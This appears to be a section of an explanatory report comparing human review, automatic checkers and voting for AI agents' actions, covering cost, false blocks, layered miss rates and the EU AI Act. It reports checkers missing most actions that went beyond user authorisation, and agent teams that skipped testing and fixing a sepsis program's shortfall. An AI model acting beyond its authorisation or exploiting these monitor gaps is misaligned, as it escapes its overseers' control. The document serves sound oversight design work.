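Li and Hai also show that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than approval with some dissent. This can happen when the reviewers' errors overlap more on bad actions than on good ones. For example, every reviewer may approve a well-disguised bad action, while one or two reject a sound but unusual one. Before letting an agent act on unanimous votes, a developer should therefore check how often such votes are wrong on similar steps, including deliberately misleading ones.

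## What does each strategy cost for the reliability it adds?

Suppose an agent takes 50 consequential steps and has a 1% chance of getting each one wrong. It repairs every error that a reviewer catches, but any uncaught error ruins the task. Without review, the agent completes the task about 61% of the time (0.99^50).

A reviewer with catch rate c reduces the error rate per step from 1% to 1% × (1 − c). At the rates from Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, a person who catches 13.6% of errors raises the success rate of the 50-step task to about 65%, and a checker that catches 89% raises it to about 95%. If copies of the agent vote on each step with a required lead of three, and they err independently, they pick a wrong action about once in a million steps, so the task almost always succeeds. But if one in five errors is shared by all the copies, voting can't remove those errors,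 and the success rate is 0.998^50, or about 90%.

| Strategy | Tasks completed | Model calls | Person's time | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 61% | 50 | none | none |
| Person who catches 13.6% | 65% | 50 | 4 minutes | 4 minutes, plus waiting for the person |
| Person who catches 80% | 90% | 50 | 28 minutes | 28 minutes, plus waiting for the person |
| Checker that catches 20% | 67% | 100 | none | 2.5 minutes |
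| Checker that catches 89% | 95% | 100 | none | 2.5 minutes |
| Voting, independent errors | over 99.9% | about 150 | none | little, if votes run in parallel |
| Voting, one error in five shared | 90% | about 150 | none | little, if votes run in parallel |

To calculate the times, we assumed that the first person spends 5 seconds on each prompt and the second spends 33 seconds, as the most successful group did in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. We also assumed that each automatic check takes 3 seconds, which was typical of Caper, the system that runs a command before approving it. The table does not include false blocks or the extra calls for repairs.

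The example in the table shows only how the quantities interact. It does not rank the strategies, because the catch rates are for different kinds of error. The 13.6% and 89% catch rates are for commands meant to be clearly dangerous. Dastidar's checker caught 20% of the errors in spreadsheets that an agent had already checked. The 80% is an assumption, close to the rate Hossain and colleagues' volunteers achieved when half the requests were bad. The voting rows use invented error rates.

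### Changing the assumptions

The careful person and the vote with shared errors both reach a 90% success rate because each misses a fifth of the errors. Voting with a sufficient lead catches the errors that the copies don't share. It beats the checker, which catches 89% of errors, only if the copies share less than 11% of theirs. If they share half, the success rate falls to 78%.

In some kinds of work, shared errors are common. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran Claude Opus 4.8 ten times on each of a set of tasks from banking, law and consulting. When all ten runs agreed on a value, it was wrong 34% of the time. When they disagreed, the most common value was right 47% of the time, although at least one run had the right value in 74% of cases. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right is doing much easier work, so these figures can't be used for the missing number in the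 example.

A catch rate of 20% is also plausible outside spreadsheets. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested Claude Code's checker on deliberately ambiguous tasks. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the checker let through 115 of 142 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, so it caught 19%. Some of the misses were file edits that never reached the checker, but it also missed about 70% of the unauthorised actions it did review.

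Longer tasks widen the gaps between the rows. Over 500 steps, the agent succeeds less than 1% of the time without review, about 1% with the person who catches 13.6% of errors, and 58% with the checker that catches 89%. With voting, it succeeds 37% of the time if the copies share a fifth of their errors and over 99.9% if they share none.

### People's time, computing and delay

Over 100 tasks, the quick reviewer in the table spends about 7 hours and prevents about 4 failures. The careful one spends 46 hours and prevents 30. With these assumed times, both spend about an hour and a half per failure prevented, so quick review is no more efficient. Either kind of review is worthwhile only if a failed task is worse than losing an hour and a half of the reviewer's time.

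The delay can be much longer than the time spent reading the prompts. If the person is doing something else and notices each prompt five minutes late, the task takes over four hours longer but uses hardly any more computing.

Voting, by contrast, adds many model calls but little waiting time. The calls don't need each other's answers, so the harness can start them together and wait only for the slowest. Suppose one call in ten takes twice as long as the others. With three parallel calls, at least one is slow on 27% of steps, and the average wait is about 16% longer than for a single call. In the 50-step example, the first three votes also disagree on about 3% of steps, and the harness then has to request more votes.

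A checker has to wait for the agent's proposal, so it always adds delay. Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, measured this with small models on school mathematics. Generating four answers in parallel took 6.5 seconds. Having a larger model choose among them whenever they differed used only 21% more tokens but raised the average wait to 10 seconds.

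Counting model calls gives only a rough idea of the computing cost, because an agent's call has two parts. The model reads the history of the task so far (input) and writes an action (output). Providers usually charge less for input that the model has recently processed and stored, called cached input. Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-VERIFIER*, include this discount in their cost formulas. If one call costs x for input and y for output, and cached input costs a fraction α of the normal price, n proposals for the same step cost

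x[1 + α(n − 1)] + ny.

Suppose input and output each make up half the cost and α is 0.1. Three proposals then cost 2.1 times as much as one, rather than three times. Adding a checker the same size as the agent's model, which reads the history at full price and writes a tenth as much as the agent, makes a step cost 1.55 times as much as an unchecked one.

Developers can reduce the cost of a checker further. For example, Anthropic's fast filter writes only one token, and its slower review reuses almost the whole prompt from the cache.

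### False blocks over 50 steps

Even a low false-block rate can interrupt many tasks. If a reviewer blocks acceptable steps at rate b, the probability of at least one false block in an error-free task of 50 steps is 1 − (1 − b)^50.

| Reviewer | False-block rate | Average per task | Error-free tasks with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's checker, both stages | 0.4% | 0.2 | 18% |
| People with a conventional prompt | 8% | 4 | 98% |
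| Claude Code's fast filter alone | 8.5% | 4 | 99% |
| People shown a statement of consequences | 14% | 7 | over 99.9% |
| Claude Code's checker on ambiguous tasks | 20% | 10 | over 99.9% |

The figures for people come from Hossain and colleagues. The 0.4% comes from ordinary use, where most actions are routine. Consequential steps look more like dangerous ones, so a checker will probably block more of them by mistake. On the ambiguous tasks, the checker wrongly blocked 22 of 111 acceptable actions. If the checker in the example had that false-block rate and caught 19% of errors, it would make about 100 false blocks for every error it caught.

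According to Anthropic, when an automatic check wrongly blocks a step, the agent usually retries once and finds another way. A person's mistaken refusal may cause a longer delay if the agent has to wait for an explanation.

The example also weakens the case for Anthropic's slower review, because more false blocks are worth accepting when an agent errs more often. With the miss rates on real overeager actions, the fast filter alone would let 97% of tasks succeed, compared with 92% when the slower review can lift its blocks. It would also make four more false blocks per task. If each false block wastes a minute, the fast filter alone is better when a failed task wastes more than about 80 minutes. In the earlier example, with one bad action in 1,000, that threshold was 13 hours.

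### What voting cost in practice

*Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) tested voting with two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models. Another model picked the most consistent answer instead of counting votes. On 250 questions that combine facts from several documents, 20 lines of reasoning raised the accuracy of Flash-Lite, the smaller model, by 0.4 percentage points, or one question. This used about 20 times the tokens.

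Gemini 2.5 Pro got 98% of a set of mathematics problems right with one line of reasoning, 99.2% with a vote among three and 99.6% with a vote among 15, which cost about 15 times as much as one. Loo concludes that voting is hard to justify when a model already solves most problems. That is reasonable for separate questions, but cutting errors by four-fifths matters more in a task with many steps. If a task had 50 steps that all had to be right, and each were as reliable as these answers, the chance of completing it would rise from 36% to 67% with three lines of reasoning and 82% with 15. The evidence for this improvement is thin, however, because the full set has 500 problems, so the model made at most ten errors with one line of reasoning.

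*Batch-of-Thought* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared voting with checking, using OpenAI's GPT-4o for both. For each check, a second call to the model criticised the answer, and the first could revise it. The two question sets were Winogrande, which asks whom or what an ambiguous sentence refers to, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. The costs are for the full sets.

| Method | Winogrande accuracy | Cost | GPQA accuracy | Cost |
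|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 87.2% | $1.92 | 43.9% | $2.28 |
| Vote of three | 87.0% | $5.71 | 41.4% | $6.75 |
| One answer, checked and revised | 87.9% | $5.97 | 45.9% | $7.46 |
| Vote of three checked answers | 88.9% | $23.52 | 46.7% | $34.21 |
| Answers checked in batches | 89.0% | $3.51 | 48.8% | $5.17 |

Taking three votes roughly tripled the cost and slightly lowered accuracy. Checking one answer cost about as much as the vote and did better on both sets. The cheapest way to check was to have the model review four or eight answers together, which let it compare them and avoided rereading the instructions for each one.

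The test is weaker evidence against voting than it seems. The drop may come partly from the model's settings, because the single answers used the least random setting and the votes used a more random one. The drop was also only about three questions on Winogrande and 11 on GPQA, and some of it could be chance. Finally, the test used three votes, the smallest number that can produce a majority among differing answers.

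### Voting and checking at the same budget

An extra dollar of computing can buy another vote, a check or a better model, so the fairest tests hold the budget constant. Zhang and colleagues came close by giving every method the same ten runs of each task. The tasks came from five sets of long assignments that produce reports, spreadsheets or code. These are the average scores:

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
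|---|---|---|
| Single run | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Run most consistent with the others | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Run chosen by a checker with access to the files | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| Run chosen by VeriHarness | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| Best run, chosen with the grader's scores | 62.7 | 63.1 |

The same model did the work and the checking. In VeriHarness, one part of the checker looks for evidence to settle disagreements between runs, and another tests claims that all the runs share. Letting the checker also revise the chosen run raised the averages to 53.4 and 56.1.

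About 26,000 runs cost just over $100,000, or nearly $4 each. Ten runs of a task therefore cost nearly $40, and voting on them gained less than one point. Checking gained about four points, but it used additional computing and time that the comparison does not control for.

Zou and colleagues compared ways for coding agents to use computing power on 500 real software problems. The costs are relative to a single unchecked run.

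| Method | MiniMax-M2.7 solved | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 75.5% | 1.00 | 72.6% | 1.00 |
| Model chooses among three complete runs | 75.9% | 3.50 | 74.3% | 4.19 |
| Agent's own model chooses among three actions at every step | 75.3% | 3.35 | 72.7% | 3.99 |
| Small model chooses at every step | 76.4% | 2.26 | 72.5% | 2.03 |
| Trained small model chooses at doubtful steps | 77.2% | 1.09 | 74.3% | 1.13 |

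In the last row, the small model scores each proposed action, and only a low score triggers a request for alternatives, which happened at fewer than 4% of steps. This method matched or beat others that cost three or four times as much. The gains are less than two points, though, and results varied by about one point between repeated runs. The cost figures also exclude the small model because it ran locally.

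*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) similarly compared two ways of judging whether a solution is right. One method asked a model for up to 64 votes. The other split the solution into parts, looked for possible errors and checked each possible error. The second method did at least as well as voting at every token budget shown, although the budgets were approximate.

*Maestro Order* (Aksu, 2026) reports a much larger advantage for checking in a simulation, where checking needs about 12 calls to reach 99% reliability and voting needs about 90. Voting needs so many calls mainly because each simulated voter is right only 62% of the time. In the 50-step example, each copy is right 99% of the time, so three votes are usually enough. Even with the simulated voters, sampling until one answer leads by ten votes would reach the same reliability with about 41 votes. The simulation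 also assumes a good checker, one that accepts right answers six times as often as wrong ones.

### Would a stronger model be better?

Before adding many votes or checks, a developer should find out whether a better model could do the work alone. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) took 16 votes from one model on each of 150 competition mathematics questions, and let eight answers from a second model overrule the majority if enough of them agreed. When the second model was stronger, overruling often improved on the first model's vote. But it never clearly beat a vote among the stronger model's eight answers alone, which used a third as many responses.

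One reason is that in 57% of the cases where the majority was wrong, none of the first model's 16 responses was right.

In the test by Agrawal and colleagues, small models gained 3 to 5 points in accuracy from taking four votes instead of one answer. Calling the larger checker once when the votes differed added another 6 to 13 points and used fewer tokens than the three extra votes. When the small models checked themselves, accuracy fell by 2 to 3 points. But the researchers did not test the larger model answering alone, so the small models may have contributed little. They also did not test eight votes, and they treated tokens from the large and small models as equally expensive.

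The stronger model does not always give better answers. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) compared these options on questions about videos. On one set, the model used as a checker did better, and cost less, when it answered the questions itself than when it chose among another model's answers. On a second set, the other model's majority vote did better than the checker's own answers. A developer can find out which case applies by testing both approaches on a sample of questions with known answers.

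Repeated runs of a cheap model can also be good value when the aim is to collect findings rather than agree on one answer. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) used models to examine 8,115 possible security flaws in Pillow, a software library for images. One run of GPT-5-mini cost about $161 and reported 78% of the flaws that GPT-5.5 reported for about $900. Ten runs combined reported at least 97% of them, but cost more than one run of GPT-5.5. Combining runs keeps flaws that only one run reported, which a majority vote would discard. It also keeps every false alarm, and the repeated runs stopped before the stage that tests whether the reported flaws are real.

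## How can the three be combined?

A developer can use all three remedies on one task and keep the expensive ones for the few steps that need them. The usual order runs from cheap to expensive:

1. Fixed rules settle the obvious cases in milliseconds. They might allow any command that only reads files and reject any that would erase a whole disk.
2. A model checks the remaining actions.
3. If the check leaves doubt, the harness samples the step several more times and compares the proposals.
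4. A person decides what is still unresolved, along with any actions for which the developer always requires approval.

For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up old branches". The rules let the agent list the branches, but the checker can't determine whether the user meant the remote ones, so the harness requests five proposals. Three would delete local branches and two would delete remote ones. The harness then prompts the user to say which they meant, so the user answers one specific question instead of approving every command.

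In a hypothetical run of 1,000 steps, the rules settle 700, the checker 270 and the extra samples 20. A person then reads prompts for the remaining 10, which takes under six minutes at 33 seconds each, compared with about nine hours for all 1,000. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a shorter sequence, in which Claude Code prompts the user after repeated blocks.

### When miss rates multiply

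Suppose a checker misses 10% of dangerous actions, a person misses 20%, and the harness runs an action only if both approve it. If their errors are independent, both miss 10% × 20% = 2% of dangerous actions. But if the person misses everything that the checker misses, the joint miss rate is 10% and the person adds no protection. Most real cases lie in between. With a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, the joint miss rate is 5.6%, nearly three times the rate for independent errors.

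The joint miss rate always equals the first layer's miss rate multiplied by the second layer's miss rate *on the actions the first layer missed*. In the experiment by Anthropic, for example, testers missed 86% of all the planted commands but 95% of those the checker had let through. A developer should therefore test the second layer on the first layer's actual misses. If 5% of dangerous actions look harmless to every layer, even ten layers together will miss at least 5%.

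Miss rates also multiply only if every layer reviews the action. In the usual order, an early layer's approval often ends the review, so the person never sees what that layer missed. The next table compares four arrangements of the same checker and person, assuming that they err independently, that 1% of actions are dangerous, and that the checker wrongly blocks 5% of acceptable actions and the person 8%. In the last row, the checker refers only uncertain cases to the person, which are 26% of the dangerous actions and 7% of the acceptable ones.

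| Arrangement | Dangerous actions that run | Acceptable actions blocked | Actions the person reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker alone | 10% | 5% | none |
| Checker and person must both approve | 2% | 13% | 94% |
| Person reviews the checker's blocks and can lift them | 28% | 0.4% | 6% |
| Person decides only the doubtful cases | 9% | 1.6% | 7% |

In the third arrangement, the person makes the system less safe. The checker misses 10% of dangerous actions, and the person then wrongly releases a fifth of the 90% it caught. Referring only the doubtful cases to the person reduces both kinds of error, but the miss rate falls only slightly because the checker still confidently approves some dangerous actions.

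Only the second arrangement reaches 2%, and it requires the person to read nearly every action. Approval fatigue would probably soon raise the person's miss rate well above 20%. It makes more sense to require both approvals only when an error would be harmful enough to meet the rule for asking.

### Disagreement as a signal

A harness can find doubtful steps by looking for disagreement between samples. Krishnamaneni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculated when this works. In the calculation, nine voters answer a yes-or-no question, and each is normally wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. In one case in ten, a shared failure, such as reliance on the same faulty source, makes each voter wrong 80% of the time. A verifier that errs 2% of the time can replace the majority's answer, but it checks only about a quarter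 of the cases.

Without checks, the majority is wrong 11.57% of the time. Checking the close votes (5–4 and 6–3) lowers this to 7.93%, while checking the same number of cases at random lowers it only to 9.06%. Random checks work better if voters are wrong 90% of the time during a shared failure. The error rate is then 11.75% without checks, 9.98% with checks on close votes and 9.41% with random checks.

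The model's probabilities show why. They determine how often the majority is wrong for each split of the votes:

| Split | Majority wrong, if voters err 80% of the time in a shared failure | Majority wrong, if they err 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5–4 | 26.0% | 20.8% |
| 6–3 | 11.2% | 4.2% |
| 7–2 | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| 8–1 | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| 9–0 | 10.0% | 24.3% |

When each voter is wrong 80% of the time in a shared failure, all nine are wrong together in 13% of such failures (0.8^9). At 90%, this rises to 39%, and nearly a quarter of unanimous votes are wrong. A large margin may therefore reflect one mistake that all the voters share. Checking close votes misses these cases, and more than two-thirds of the checks go to 6–3 votes, which are wrong only 4.2% of the time. Checking the unanimous votes first and then the 5–4 votes works best, lowering the error rate to 6.73%.

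The verifier also needs to avoid the failures that the voters share. If voters err 80% of the time in a shared failure and the verifier always errs, checking every case gives an error rate of 11.80%, slightly worse than checking none. With no shared failures, checking only the 5–4 votes cuts the error rate from 1.96% to 0.47%.

These calculations use invented voters, and a developer won't know in advance which column of the table applies. Krishnamaneni recommends finding out by measuring how often the majority and the verifier are wrong at every vote margin, using cases with known answers. In the VeriHarness test, the most common value was wrong more often when the runs disagreed, but about a third of the unanimous values were wrong too, so checking only the disagreements would have missed many errors.

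### Four models and a few human decisions

In *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025) used disagreement between models to decide which cases people should read. They had collected errors that language models made when analysing security threats and wanted to sort them into 15 types, such as relying on an outdated report. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, each assigned a type to every error, then saw one another's answers and chose again. People inspected a case if the models disagreed or if an answer changed between rounds, which happened in fewer than 1.8% of cases.

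To test the method, the researchers compared the share of each type in its results with the share in labels made by people. The shares differed by an average of about 0.6 percentage points, compared with 1.0 points without the human inspection and 4.6 points without the second round. This comparison doesn't show how often the method was right, because two sets of labels can contain the same share of each type and still disagree about many individual cases.

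The 1.8% is also surprisingly low for a choice among 15 types. When GPT-5 and Gemini sorted the errors separately for comparison, GPT-5 put 10.3% of them in one type and Gemini put 5.8% in it. If they judged the same cases, they must have disagreed on at least 4% of them. The models may have had different instructions in that test, but a developer shouldn't expect so few human decisions elsewhere.

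### A second person as tiebreaker

Disagreement can also determine when to consult another person. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tests a method in which a person and an AI judge a case independently. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides.

Suppose each person is right with probability h and the AI with probability m, all independently. The final answer is right with probability

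hm + h²(1 − m) + (1 − h)mh.

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The other two cover cases where only one of them is right and the second person agrees with that one. At h = 70% and m = 80%, the method is right 82.6% of the time, more often than the AI alone or a vote among three people (78.4%). It needs an average of 1.38 people per case, compared with 2.42 for a vote that stops as soon as two people agree.

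If the AI is right 90% of the time, the method does worse than the AI alone, at 86.8%. The final answer differs from the AI's only when both people reject it, so the people help only if their shared answer is more likely to be right than the AI's. Two independent people who are each right 70% of the time are right in 84.5% of the cases where they agree. Adding them therefore helps when the AI is right 80% of the time, but not when it is right 90% of the time.

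Berger and colleagues applied the method to recorded decisions from six datasets: two on skin cancer diagnosis, two on geopolitical forecasts, one on deepfake videos and one on predictions of whether defendants would be rearrested. The method beat a three-person vote by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points with 28% to 44% fewer human decisions, and it also beat votes among 15 people.

But the AI alone was more accurate than the method in all six. People's errors also overlapped, so their agreement was weaker evidence than the formula assumes. The method is therefore most useful where a person must approve every decision for legal or ethical reasons, because it makes approval cheaper and more accurate than a vote among people.

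A majority vote between two people and an automatic checker would be a poor way to approve an agent's routine commands. At least one person would still have to judge every case, and two inattentive people could overrule a good checker. At the miss rates in Anthropic's experiment, and assuming independent errors, about 77% of dangerous commands would run, compared with 11% if the checker decided alone. Letting either a person or the checker block a command would be much safer.

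### What deployed systems do

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, studied agents that organisations were already using. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses from people who build agents, 86 of whom had a system in production or a pilot. Only 31 of these answered the question about how they evaluate their agent's work, and they could choose several methods:

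| Method | Teams | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Review by people | 23 | 74% |
| A model as judge | 16 | 52% |
| Fixed rules | 13 | 42% |
| Both people and a model | 12 | 39% |

With so few answers, the true share of such teams that rely on people could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 86%. The respondents came mainly from university events, an online course and the researchers' professional networks, so they may not represent developers in general. The survey also closed ten months before Claude Code made an automatic check its default, and practice may have changed since.

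The question was about how teams judge whether an agent's output is correct. Teams can do this during development as well as when the agent is in use, so the answers don't show how many actions people approve one by one. They also don't show how many errors each method catches, or whether teams that combine methods have more reliable agents.

Every interviewed team that used a model as a judge also used human review. The model rated its confidence in each answer, and experts read the answers with low ratings and a random sample of those with high ratings. The random sample gives a team a chance to catch high-confidence mistakes, such as the wrong unanimous votes in Krishnamaneni's calculation.

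Many teams also limited the harm an agent could do. One agent that investigates software faults can read the live systems but can't change them, so it writes a report for engineers to act on. Of the 60 deployed systems for which the survey had an answer, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Such short runs make human review practical but give up much of the automation.

### Who is responsible?

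Adding reviewers can make each of them less careful if everyone expects somebody else to catch the problem. Psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility*. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found something similar among AI agents. They compared a single agent with a team of nine, a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. The task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average, but no program could do both.

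The teams' programs caught fewer cases. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, and 35 or 36 points with Opus 4.6 and 4.7. It was about five points or less with the other two. Teams were less likely to test the whole program, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix the problem once they noticed it. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the average gap, but the researchers only observed the behaviours, so they can't be sure that the behaviours caused the gap.

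Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were explicitly told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety did not reliably help either. Naming one programmer as *safety lead*, with authority to change any file, helped more. Averaged over the five models, a safety lead raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 percentage points compared with an ordinary team, though it made no difference with Opus 4.1. A written safety specification raised the share by 15 points, and using both raised it by 32. The combination was also the most reliable remedy in a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, but with Opus 4.6 it only partly closed the gap.

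The agents in these teams were building software rather than approving one another's actions, and all were Claude models. Still, a layered review could fail in the same way. The human reviewer may assume the checker has examined a command, while the checker's developer relies on the reviewer to catch what it misses. An organisation can guard against this by making one person responsible for the joint miss rate, with the authority to change any layer or stop the agent.

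The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight for *high-risk* systems, a legal category for uses of AI that could seriously affect people's health, safety or rights. Its *Article 14* will require providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice malfunctions, override its output and stop it safely. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Oversight measures have to suit the system's risks and autonomy, so the law doesn't require a person to approve every step.

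The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

These requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. According to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, the change postponed the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, an online copy of *Article 14* gives the date as 2 August 2028. Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, so providers will have to find their own way to show that the oversight is effective.
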